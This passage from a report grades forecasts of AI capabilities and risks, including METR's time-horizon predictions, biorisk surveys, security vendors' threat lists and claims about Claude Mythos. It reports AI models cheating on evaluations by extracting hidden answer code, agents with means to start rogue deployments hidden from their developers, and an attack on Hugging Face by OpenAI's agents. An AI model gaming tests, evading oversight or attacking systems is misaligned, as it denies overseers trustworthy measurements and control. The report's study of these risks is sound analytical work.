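Apollo warned in its paper that its forecasts might be too conservative because they left out extra computing at run time. Most of the models in its data answered fairly directly. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, began a shift to models that reason much more before they answer, which let developers raise scores by paying for more reasoning. The warning fits the large misses on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not the result on SWE-bench Verified, unless that benchmark's flawed problems hid some of the gain.

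A simpler explanation that fits all three of Apollo's errors is that its forecasts were less accurate when the data behind them came from weaker elicitation. Many teams had competed for high scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Apollo's forecast was slightly too high. Few had tried on Cybench, and the forecast was much too low. RE-Bench had no high-elicitation data, and the forecast was too low by even more.

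A rough calculation supports this. Going from low to high elicitation raised Apollo's forecast for SWE-bench Verified from 54% to 87%, which multiplies the odds of success by 5.7. Multiplying the odds in the low-elicitation forecast for Cybench by the same amount gives a forecast of 87%, which is much closer to the actual 82% than Apollo's forecast of 66%. The calculation assumes that better prompts and tools help as much with hacking as with coding, and nobody knew in early 2025 whether they do.

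The starting point matters for RE-Bench too. Apollo used METR's data, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.51. The survey gave respondents a score of 0.61 for the same model, based on the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each task. Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro likewise combined 16 attempts of two hours each. Survey respondents were therefore forecasting the kind of score that eventually settled the question, while Apollo was extrapolating from scores on a less demanding kind of test.

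The survey's own error on Cybench may have come partly from a different problem, a starting score that was too low. Its organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, because they didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1. The median respondent expected the odds of success to triple during the year. Tripling the odds from 45% would have given a forecast of about 71%, so the wrong starting score could account for nearly half of the 20-point error.

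Some respondents also thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny. This was a mistake about what companies would disclose rather than about what models can do.

Hacking ability also grew unusually fast. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months (growing to 2.8 times as long in a year). By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months (almost six times as long in a year). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models substantially exceeded both trends. AISI was testing the models itself and still had to revise its estimate this much, so Apollo could hardly have got the pace right a year earlier.

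### Were risks harder to predict than scores?

A high benchmark score doesn't by itself show that a model is dangerous. Google, for example, judged that Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench results were still well below the level at which it would worry about AI automating its research.

The survey's respondents also forecast changes in OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the hacking rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the rating for models acting autonomously would do the same. Both happened within months. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but Epoch AI counts that as having happened too.

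Treating the three medians as one forecaster's probabilities gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. But this depends heavily on the weapons question. OpenAI changed its definitions in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved. Epoch AI later resolved it, judging that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition. Without that question, the score is a respectable 0.14, but it rests on only two events.

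Survey respondents did badly on some other real-world questions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained it. They also overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

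The most careful studies are of biological risk, although the forecasters were not assurance firms. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

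Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had already reached it by April 2025. This forecast of a test score was off by more than five years, so scores aren't always easy to predict. The AI Digest respondents followed AI closely and could extrapolate from recent results, while the biologists were asked about a new test and had much less to go on.

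Forecasters in a second study made the opposite error, overestimating how much AI would help novices with laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had AI models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

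Virologists did worst, predicting that 40% of the novices with AI would succeed, while the generalist forecasters predicted 16%. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain. But the two studies suggest that experts can underestimate AI's knowledge and still overestimate how much it helps a beginner in the laboratory.

After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. A single year's outcome will hardly show whether they were right to lower it, because such outbreaks are rare.

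## Have forecasts of low risk over the next six months held up?

In November 2025 the nonprofit METR thought it unlikely that, over the next six months, OpenAI's models would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or become capable of rogue replication. Rogue replication means acquiring and keeping the resources to run independently of humans while evading shutdown. The six months ended in May 2026, so both predictions can now be graded.

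Unlike the opinions from Apollo Research and Irregular quoted earlier, these predictions had a deadline, and METR published most of the calculation behind them. This makes them a useful comparison, though they don't count towards the commercial firms' record.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Both predictions start from the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model would complete half the time. The test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

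METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. Most of these times come from contractors, whom *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR describes as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They work as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. (If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) Where it has no reliable human times, METR uses estimates. The contractors start each task without prior context, as a new employee would, so someone who already knew the code would probably be quicker.

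The model then attempts every task, six times each in the current version. Reviewers look for cheating, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The formula that METR (2026) gives can be rearranged as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p is the model's predicted chance of success, h is its 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

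GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the OpenAI model that METR tested in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.8. With that β, the curve gives the model roughly a 90% chance of completing a ten-minute task, 30% for an eight-hour task and 16% for a 20-hour task.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and models usually finish them much faster than people do. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

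### The trend and its revision

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using 228 tasks instead of 170, and found faster recent growth.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (old estimates for the earliest models) |
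| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 165 days grows 4.6 times in a year, and one that doubles every 131 days grows 6.9 times.

This revision came mostly from the choice of tasks. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecast made with the old tasks therefore can't be compared directly with a result from the new ones, which makes the forecasts below harder to grade.

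### What METR predicted

METR had made a similar judgement about GPT-5 in August 2025, but only for "incremental" development. It defined this as improvement no greater than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design or access to tools. The judgement was almost impossible to refute, because it did not apply to any model that improved by more. METR acknowledged the circularity and switched to a fixed period of six months.

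For the new prediction, METR needed an upper limit on how good OpenAI's models might be by spring 2026. Its measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR accounted for this uncertainty with a bootstrap, the kind of random resampling that Apollo used for its ranges. It drew families of related tasks at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task. Each resample gave a different horizon for the model and a different growth rate for OpenAI's models.

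METR projected each resample forward at its own growth rate. It also moved the starting point 60 days earlier, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in house for some time before the release. The extra 60 days of growth raise the projection by about a fifth if horizons double every seven months, and by about two-fifths if they double every four.

Finally, METR took the 97.5th percentile for each date, which only one in 40 projections exceeded. For April 2026 this "worst-case" horizon was 13 hours 25 minutes, five times the measured horizon. METR thought most calculations of this kind would give less than 20 hours, and said confidential information from OpenAI supported that limit.

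The next step, inferring danger from time horizons, depended more on judgement. Models with a horizon below 20 hours would still fail more than half the time at projects that take an expert longer than 20 hours, such as writing a text-based adventure game to a specification. They would also fail more than a fifth of the time at many day-long tasks. METR had found that agents do worse in messy real situations than on tests. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

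METR thought a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation of engineering, because people have to review what the AI writes. If reviewing and correcting the AI's code takes 15% as long as writing it by hand, even an AI that wrote code instantly could make an engineer at most 6.7 times as fast (1/0.15). METR thought rogue replication was even further off, because the model would have to carry out complex operations reliably while police or fraud investigators tried to stop it.

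METR's forecast applied only if there was no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no especially large increase in computing power. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR could not verify, for example that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. OpenAI had the right to approve the text.

### How good was the number?

METR measured OpenAI's later models only on the new tasks. The table gives its estimates for those models and for two Anthropic models from the same period.

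| Model | Developer | Release | 50% time horizon, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | April 2026 | Probably at least 16 h |

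The limit held for OpenAI, whose highest figure, 6 hours 34 minutes, is about half the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. The margin is wider after adjusting for METR's move to new tasks, which raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's figure by almost half, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes. Raising the worst case by the same proportion gives nearly 20 hours, three times OpenAI's highest figure.

This evidence has two gaps. METR had not published a figure for GPT-5.5 when it updated its list on 8 May 2026. The prediction also covered models that OpenAI had developed but not released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, could already have existed in late April if the 60-day allowance was about right. METR's standard estimate for it, 11.3 hours, is also below the limit, but METR doesn't consider that estimate robust.

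Passing this test is only weak evidence of forecasting skill, because a sound 97.5th percentile should hold 39 times out of 40. METR's central forecast would be a more informative test, but METR didn't publish one for April. Five months of growth from 3 hours 57 minutes gives about 6.5 hours if the doubling time is seven months, and about 9.4 hours if it is four months. OpenAI's published results are close to the slower trend.

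Anthropic's results are harder to interpret. METR's interval for Mythos's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the true value could be below the original limit of 13 hours 25 minutes or well above the adjusted limit of nearly 20 hours. The forecast was about OpenAI, so this result doesn't count against it, but the result matters to anyone who took METR's conclusion as reassurance about the whole industry.

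METR could not easily have reached the same conclusion about Anthropic by the same method. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old tasks, but METR gave an interval that stretched to 21 hours. That is already above METR's 20-hour limit, before any allowance for future progress. (The new tasks later brought the top of the interval down to about 12 hours.)

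One of METR's more concrete predictions also looks doubtful. METR said AI systems would probably still fail more than half the time at projects such as rebuilding a Flash video game just by interacting with it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes a similar test, MirrorCode, in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Agents could complete some that would take people weeks. The report gives no success rate, so this doesn't refute the prediction. But it suggests that a 20-hour limit was too low for projects where an agent can easily check its own progress, even if it was about right for METR's usual mix of tasks.

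### Did AI make researchers ten times faster?

A tenfold speed-up in AI research had probably not happened by May 2026. The most direct evidence about OpenAI is METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a more advanced model than those OpenAI had released by May. METR (2026) concluded that even this model would not enable fully automated AI research, and METR had previously argued that a tenfold speed-up would need something close to full automation.

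There is more evidence about Anthropic, which reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so research should have increased by less. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate the increase. All the models gave a more than twofold gain in research from coding agents alone, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

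METR later investigated with much greater access. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

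METR's prediction was about how much faster researchers work with AI than without it, while the later investigation was about how fast models improve. Model improvement also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take, so researchers could have sped up more than twofold. The investigation also covers months after the deadline. Even so, a tenfold speed-up by May would be hard to reconcile with only a doubling in the pace of progress by the autumn.

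Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A randomised trial with software developers is a more open method, but its sample was skewed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February explains that some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed that work up. The raw results therefore probably understated how much AI sped up developers' work.

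So METR's first prediction held up, but its threshold was very high. A doubling in the pace of AI progress is a major change, and readers couldn't tell from "unlikely to exceed tenfold" whether to expect one. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. Probabilities for speed-ups of 1.5, 2, 5 and 10 times would have been far more useful to a regulator and would have exposed the error.

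METR criticised Anthropic for a related fault. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Another was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

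In November 2025, METR assumed that AI would perform less well on real work than on tests, which was one of its main reasons for expecting low risk. Some evidence supports this assumption. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam presents this gap as a criticism of forecasts built on METR's chart.

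### Rogue replication and rogue deployments

On 19 May 2026, exactly six months after the prediction, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This finding might seem to contradict the prediction.

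Rogue replication is much harder than a rogue deployment, which could consist of a few agents running unnoticed on the developer's own computers for a short time. To replicate in METR's sense, a model must obtain the resources it needs, keep them and avoid being shut down. METR found that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. Agents that could not do this inside the company were probably not capable of rogue replication either, so the finding supports the November prediction.

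The finding also concerns what agents could have done, and METR did not report that any had started such a deployment. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which METR investigated in August, does not settle the question either, because a self-sustaining system would have to do more than break into another company's computers.

The second prediction therefore also counts as correct, but only provisionally. METR both made the prediction and supplied the main evidence for grading it, and its testers may have missed a capability. The assessment ended in mid-March, so it doesn't cover the last two months of the period.

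METR also warned, without giving a specific date, that rogue deployments would become substantially harder to stop "in the coming months". It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026, which could at least show whether they had become harder or easier to stop.

### How the test wore out

METR's method needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200, and the fitted curve would give little indication of which.

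METR's old test was already near its limit when METR made its forecast. To estimate the longest horizon the test could measure, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. This composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes with seven faulty tasks excluded. METR did not think the test had reached its limit, because any single real model would do much worse than the composite. But METR's worst-case prediction for April was 13 hours 25 minutes, which the old test could barely have measured.

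The new version helped only briefly. It has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. By early 2026 METR described the new version as "nearly saturated", and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are slow to produce because someone has to design them and skilled people have to spend days completing them. Models seem to have partly saturated the MirrorCode benchmark while it was still in development.

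Cheating made the results even less reliable. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method, and it normally marks the run as a failure. Whether cheating runs counted as failures used to make little difference to the results, but by mid-2026 it could change them completely. The figures for GPT-5.4 come from an AI-generated news item, Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, but the lower figure matches METR's own estimate.

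| Model | Horizon if cheating fails | Horizon if cheating succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (old tasks) | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 50 min | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 13 h | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h | Over 270 h | At least 24 |

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. It isn't obvious how to score such a run, because marking it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while marking it as a success gives the model credit for cheating. METR also tried discarding those runs, but this left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

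METR treated none of the three estimates as robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it weakens any forecast that applies only "if trends hold". METR could check a new model against the trend in November 2025, but by June 2026 it was using the trend to help decide how capable the new model was, which makes a sudden break from the trend harder to notice.

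The problem remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Other predictions about time horizons have met the same difficulty. In an informal poll, METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the longest horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Only ten or twelve people answered each question. Mythos probably passed 16 hours in April, eight months early. Another forecast, from early 2026, had a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Its author decided within about a month that it had underestimated AI, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Both forecasts may well have been too low, but METR's January task set can't show by how much, because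 it can't reliably measure horizons of 24 hours or more.

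## Have security vendors' threat predictions come true?

Companies that sell security for AI systems often publish lists of the threats they expect in the coming year. We graded three of these lists for this report, too few to rank the vendors or represent the whole industry.

Pearcy (2025), in *AI Security*, gives six predictions for 2025 from HiddenLayer, which sells red-teaming tools. The page is dated 19 March, eleven weeks into the year. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger company best known for firewalls, made seven predictions for 2025 in *The Convergence of Cybersecurity and AI* and six for 2026 in *6 Predictions for the AI Economy*, released in November 2025. It also made two broad claims outside the numbered lists: that most advanced cyberattacks would use AI by 2026, and that 2026 would be "The Year of the Defender". That makes 21 predictions in all.

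Each of the 21 predictions is for a specific year, but none has a resolution criterion, so none can be scored strictly. The table uses a looser rule, grading a prediction if its plain meaning implies a visible change and there is some public evidence about that change. Grades for 2026 are provisional.

| List | Prediction | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer 2025 | Phishing and data leaks through AI agents will be a hot topic | Could not fail | Almost anything can be a hot topic |
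| | Trust in digital content will erode almost totally | Miss | Too severe; another vendor still expected this crisis in 2026 |
| | Organisations will test for attacks on AI models in standard red-team exercises | No measure | No share of organisations given |
| | The first formal guidelines for responding to AI incidents will appear | Open | Depends on what counts as formal |
| | AI will make attacks faster and larger | Hit | State-level attackers used AI in this way |
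| | Attacks on AI-capable computers will intensify | No measure | No starting level given |
| Palo Alto Networks 2025 | Security will shift to a single unified platform | Miss | The company still described tools as fragmented a year later |
| | Large incumbents will do better with AI than start-ups | No measure | Success undefined |
| | AI will drive security operations, with human analysts secondary | Miss | The company still described analysts as swamped |
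| | Enterprises will widely adopt secure browsers | Miss | The company still called the browser unsecured |
| | AI's energy use will get more attention | Could not fail | Already a growing concern |
| | States will steal more encrypted data to decrypt later | Could not fail | Nobody can count secret thefts |
| | Heads of IT and marketing will need to work more closely | Could not fail | A recommendation more than a forecast |
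| | Most advanced attacks will use AI by 2026 | No measure | No agreed count of advanced attacks |
| Palo Alto Networks 2026 | Executives will be unable to tell real commands from deepfakes | No measure | No number of cases given |
| | Attackers will target AI agents instead of people | Partial so far | Many flaws in agents, but no sign that attackers have given up on people |
| | Attackers will invisibly corrupt training data | Could not fail | Finding no cases would prove nothing |
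| | The first major lawsuits will hold executives liable for rogue AI agents | Open | Names an event, but "major" is undefined |
| | Government mandates and a quantum computing milestone will force a huge change of encryption | Open | Names events, but no threshold for either |
| | The browser will become the main workspace and the place to control AI | No measure | No level of use given |
| | Defenders will decisively pull ahead | Miss so far | October 2026 was a very bad month for security |

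### Early and overstated

Five of the 21 predictions could not have failed, and six more have no usable measure. Other vendors' lists contain similar predictions. IBM's *Cybersecurity trends* predicted that staff use of unapproved AI tools would prove more common and more risky "than we thought", which only IBM could refute because it depends on what IBM had thought. Trend Micro's *The Artificial Future* expected cybercrime to cost more than $10 trillion in 2025, but there is no agreed way to add up the cost of crimes that victims often hide.

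Of the seven graded predictions, one is a hit, one is a partial hit and five are misses. The hit is HiddenLayer's prediction that attackers would use AI to work faster and on a larger scale. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report discussed such attacks largely as hypothetical in 2025. Its 2026 edition describes real ones, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

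Three of the misses were probably right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed. The best evidence is Palo Alto Networks' own later statements. The company predicted that in 2025 AI would become the "driving force" in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for break-ins. In November 2025 it described those teams as "drowning in a sea of alert fatigue" and expected AI agents to relieve them in 2026. It had also predicted wide adoption of secure browsers in 2025, but later wrote of an "unsecured front door in every employee's browser". The only forecast it had cited to support the browser prediction, from the research firm Gartner, was for 2030.

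These three grades are less certain than they look because a company that sells security products has reason to describe threats as unaddressed, so the November text may exaggerate how little had changed. If it does, the company misdescribed the present rather than mispredicting the future, which is hardly better for a buyer who relies on the company. Independent surveys of what companies had installed would settle the question.

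The company's tone on quantum computers also changed sharply within a year. For 2025, it advised heads of IT to "debunk any hype" about quantum attacks on encryption, which it thought would likely become possible within a decade. For 2026, it wrote of an "existential clock" and predicted a milestone that would shorten the expected timeline from ten years to three. It made a general claim that AI had accelerated the timeline but cited no specific advance to justify the change.

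The prediction about AI agents has partly come true. Researchers have found many ways to turn agents against their owners. In a single week, for example, they reported a flaw in six coding assistants that let a malicious project show the user a harmless file name while changing a different file, and a trick that made an automated assistant publish the contents of private code. These findings show what attackers could do, but they don't confirm the company's prediction that attackers "will no longer make humans their primary target".

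Palo Alto Networks has rated its own forecasting more favorably. In a press release reprinted by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, the company said its forecast that 2025 would be the "Year of Disruption", with huge breaches taking whole companies offline, had been "proven true". The phrase "Year of Disruption" doesn't appear in the seven predictions for 2025, so the company assessed a different forecast. That forecast was also vague, and large breaches happen every year.

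### Do the predictions match the products?

HiddenLayer sells protection for AI models, and four of its six predictions are about attacking, testing or defending AI systems. The other two are about deepfakes and attackers' use of AI. HiddenLayer (2024) also announced survey results in which 96% of companies were increasing their AI security budgets for 2025, which could bring it more sales.

Palo Alto Networks' lists match its products even more closely. It predicted that customers would move to unified security platforms and secure browsers, both of which it sells. It named itself as an example of an incumbent with an advantage in AI. In its prediction about energy use, it recommended buying from fewer vendors, arguing that this reduces duplicated computing. The 2026 list describes an "AI firewall" as the only thing that can stop attacks at machine speed, and a unified platform as the "only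 viable fix" for executives worried about lawsuits.

The match supports Ignacio Sbampato's advice to read vendors' prediction lists as a guide to what they plan to sell, but it doesn't show that the predictions are wrong. A company that expects attacks on browsers has a good reason to build a safer browser, and its engineers may know more about the threat than anyone else.

### A vendor that grades itself

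Anzenna, which builds tools for monitoring AI agents, keeps a public ledger of its predictions and says it regrades them every cycle. The ledger includes the complaint that "nobody in AI security is gradable enough". Anzenna also discloses that every prediction shapes what it builds, so a wrong forecast would mean a wrong strategy.

The clearest of the five predictions in the post was that OpenAI would enter defensive security within a quarter, with a specialised model and a partner programme. Three weeks later OpenAI launched Daybreak, which had both. The prediction named a company, an event and a deadline, so it is easy to confirm that it came true. Anzenna argues that three weeks is too fast for luck, but OpenAI may already have been close to launching at the time of the prediction.

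The other predictions are harder to grade. One is that, "within two quarters", security built around coding assistants will miss most of the places where AI agents can be attacked. It has a deadline but no way to measure the share missed. Two have no deadline, including the prediction that companies will need independent monitoring of AI agents, which Anzenna is building.

The last is that companies can avoid most of the risk without blocking AI agents' actions in advance. Anzenna considers this settled by a test in which Tracebit, another security company, ran 951 attacks by AI agents against cloud accounts. Half of the successful attacks took more than 14 minutes to go from the first break-in to full control. The widely repeated figure of 60 seconds came from a single run. In 95.9% of runs, decoys planted in the accounts raised the alarm before the agent did anything critical. This is useful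 evidence against the 60-second figure, but one company's test can't establish how real attackers will behave, especially once they learn to expect decoys.

Anzenna chooses its own evidence and grades its own predictions, as the State of AI Report does. But its ledger is much easier to check than the lists from HiddenLayer and Palo Alto Networks, because Anzenna gives reasons that others can dispute.

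### Claude Mythos Preview and the "autonomous operator"

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Palo Alto Networks was among them, and it soon warned that attackers would get similar tools. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports its main claims:

- The latest models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, were "a step-change in capability".
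- They were about 50% more efficient at coding than their predecessors, enough to turn a helpful assistant into an "autonomous operator".
- Three weeks of analysis by the models matched a year of manual penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system with its owner's permission.
- With AI's help, attackers might need as little as 25 minutes between breaking in and stealing data.
- Attackers would have comparable models in about six months. The company later said that this estimate had "accelerated significantly".

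In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished between finding a flaw and exploiting it, two skills that an attack requires but that the debate had often treated as one. Finding a flaw means spotting a weakness in software, such as a line of code that lets someone corrupt the computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out exactly what to send to the program so that it crashes or does what the attacker wants.

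To measure exploitation, the review combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI found two reasons why some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one released in April, and several of the tests were too easy to show differences between the best models.

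The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so organisations were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos.

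Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a better test. Its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools, so anything Mythos found would be new. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did noticeably better than the earlier tools. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so the result may be a poor guide to ordinary software, which has more flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

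Palo Alto Networks' warning has been fairly accurate about exploitation. The company said the models could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and Cloudflare, a major internet infrastructure company, observed the same thing. Tests by the UK government's AISI also support the warning. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, becoming the first model to do so.

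The claim about penetration testing doesn't support a "step-change", because it compares AI with people rather than with earlier AI. If a model from 2025 could have done the same work in four weeks, the company's figure would still be true, but the change would be small. The 50% threshold is also arbitrary, since the company doesn't explain why an assistant should become an operator at that point.

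"Autonomous" also needs qualifying, because the simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run company's. Quinn, a journalist who covered the UK tests, reported that AISI could not determine whether Mythos could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. The vendor's 25-minute figure is likewise a best case for the attacker. A single attack that fast would make the prediction correct, so it doesn't help a buyer judge how long attacks typically take.

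The six-month window was the only part of the warning with a deadline, roughly October 2026. The company then said its estimate had accelerated but gave no new date, which made the forecast sound more urgent but also made it harder to grade. The company was right to expect rapid progress, which forecasters of Cybench scores had underestimated. But it didn't say which attackers it meant or how to tell when they had caught up.

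### The mass attack that didn't come

Epoch AI had warned that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, software makers would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Events in October tested how fast attackers could move. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that in 2024 researchers had found several bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The bugs went unrepaired because nobody could see how to exploit them. In 2026 a security team called Calif, with some help from AI, worked out how an attacker could use them to take over a server without logging in.

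The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, spent months secretly getting fixes to the largest web hosts. Word of the flaws had leaked by the time it released the fixes to everyone on 21 October. Many people expected disaster. Whittaker admits expecting a wave of mass hacks. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said officials planning for the release had expected attackers to be much faster. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the security company Malwarebytes on warnings to consider taking services offline. According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the security company watchTowr rated the flaws 10.0 for severity, the top of the scale, while PHP's own rating was 9.2.

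These ratings and warnings describe what an attacker could do, and a severity score is easily mistaken for a forecast. The nearest thing to a gradable prediction came from a security-testing consultancy. On the day of the release, PwnDefend's *How likely is successful mass exploitation of PHP2SHELL?* (2026) published an assessment that Anthropic's Claude had largely written, and told readers to treat it with caution. It split "mass exploitation" into three outcomes:

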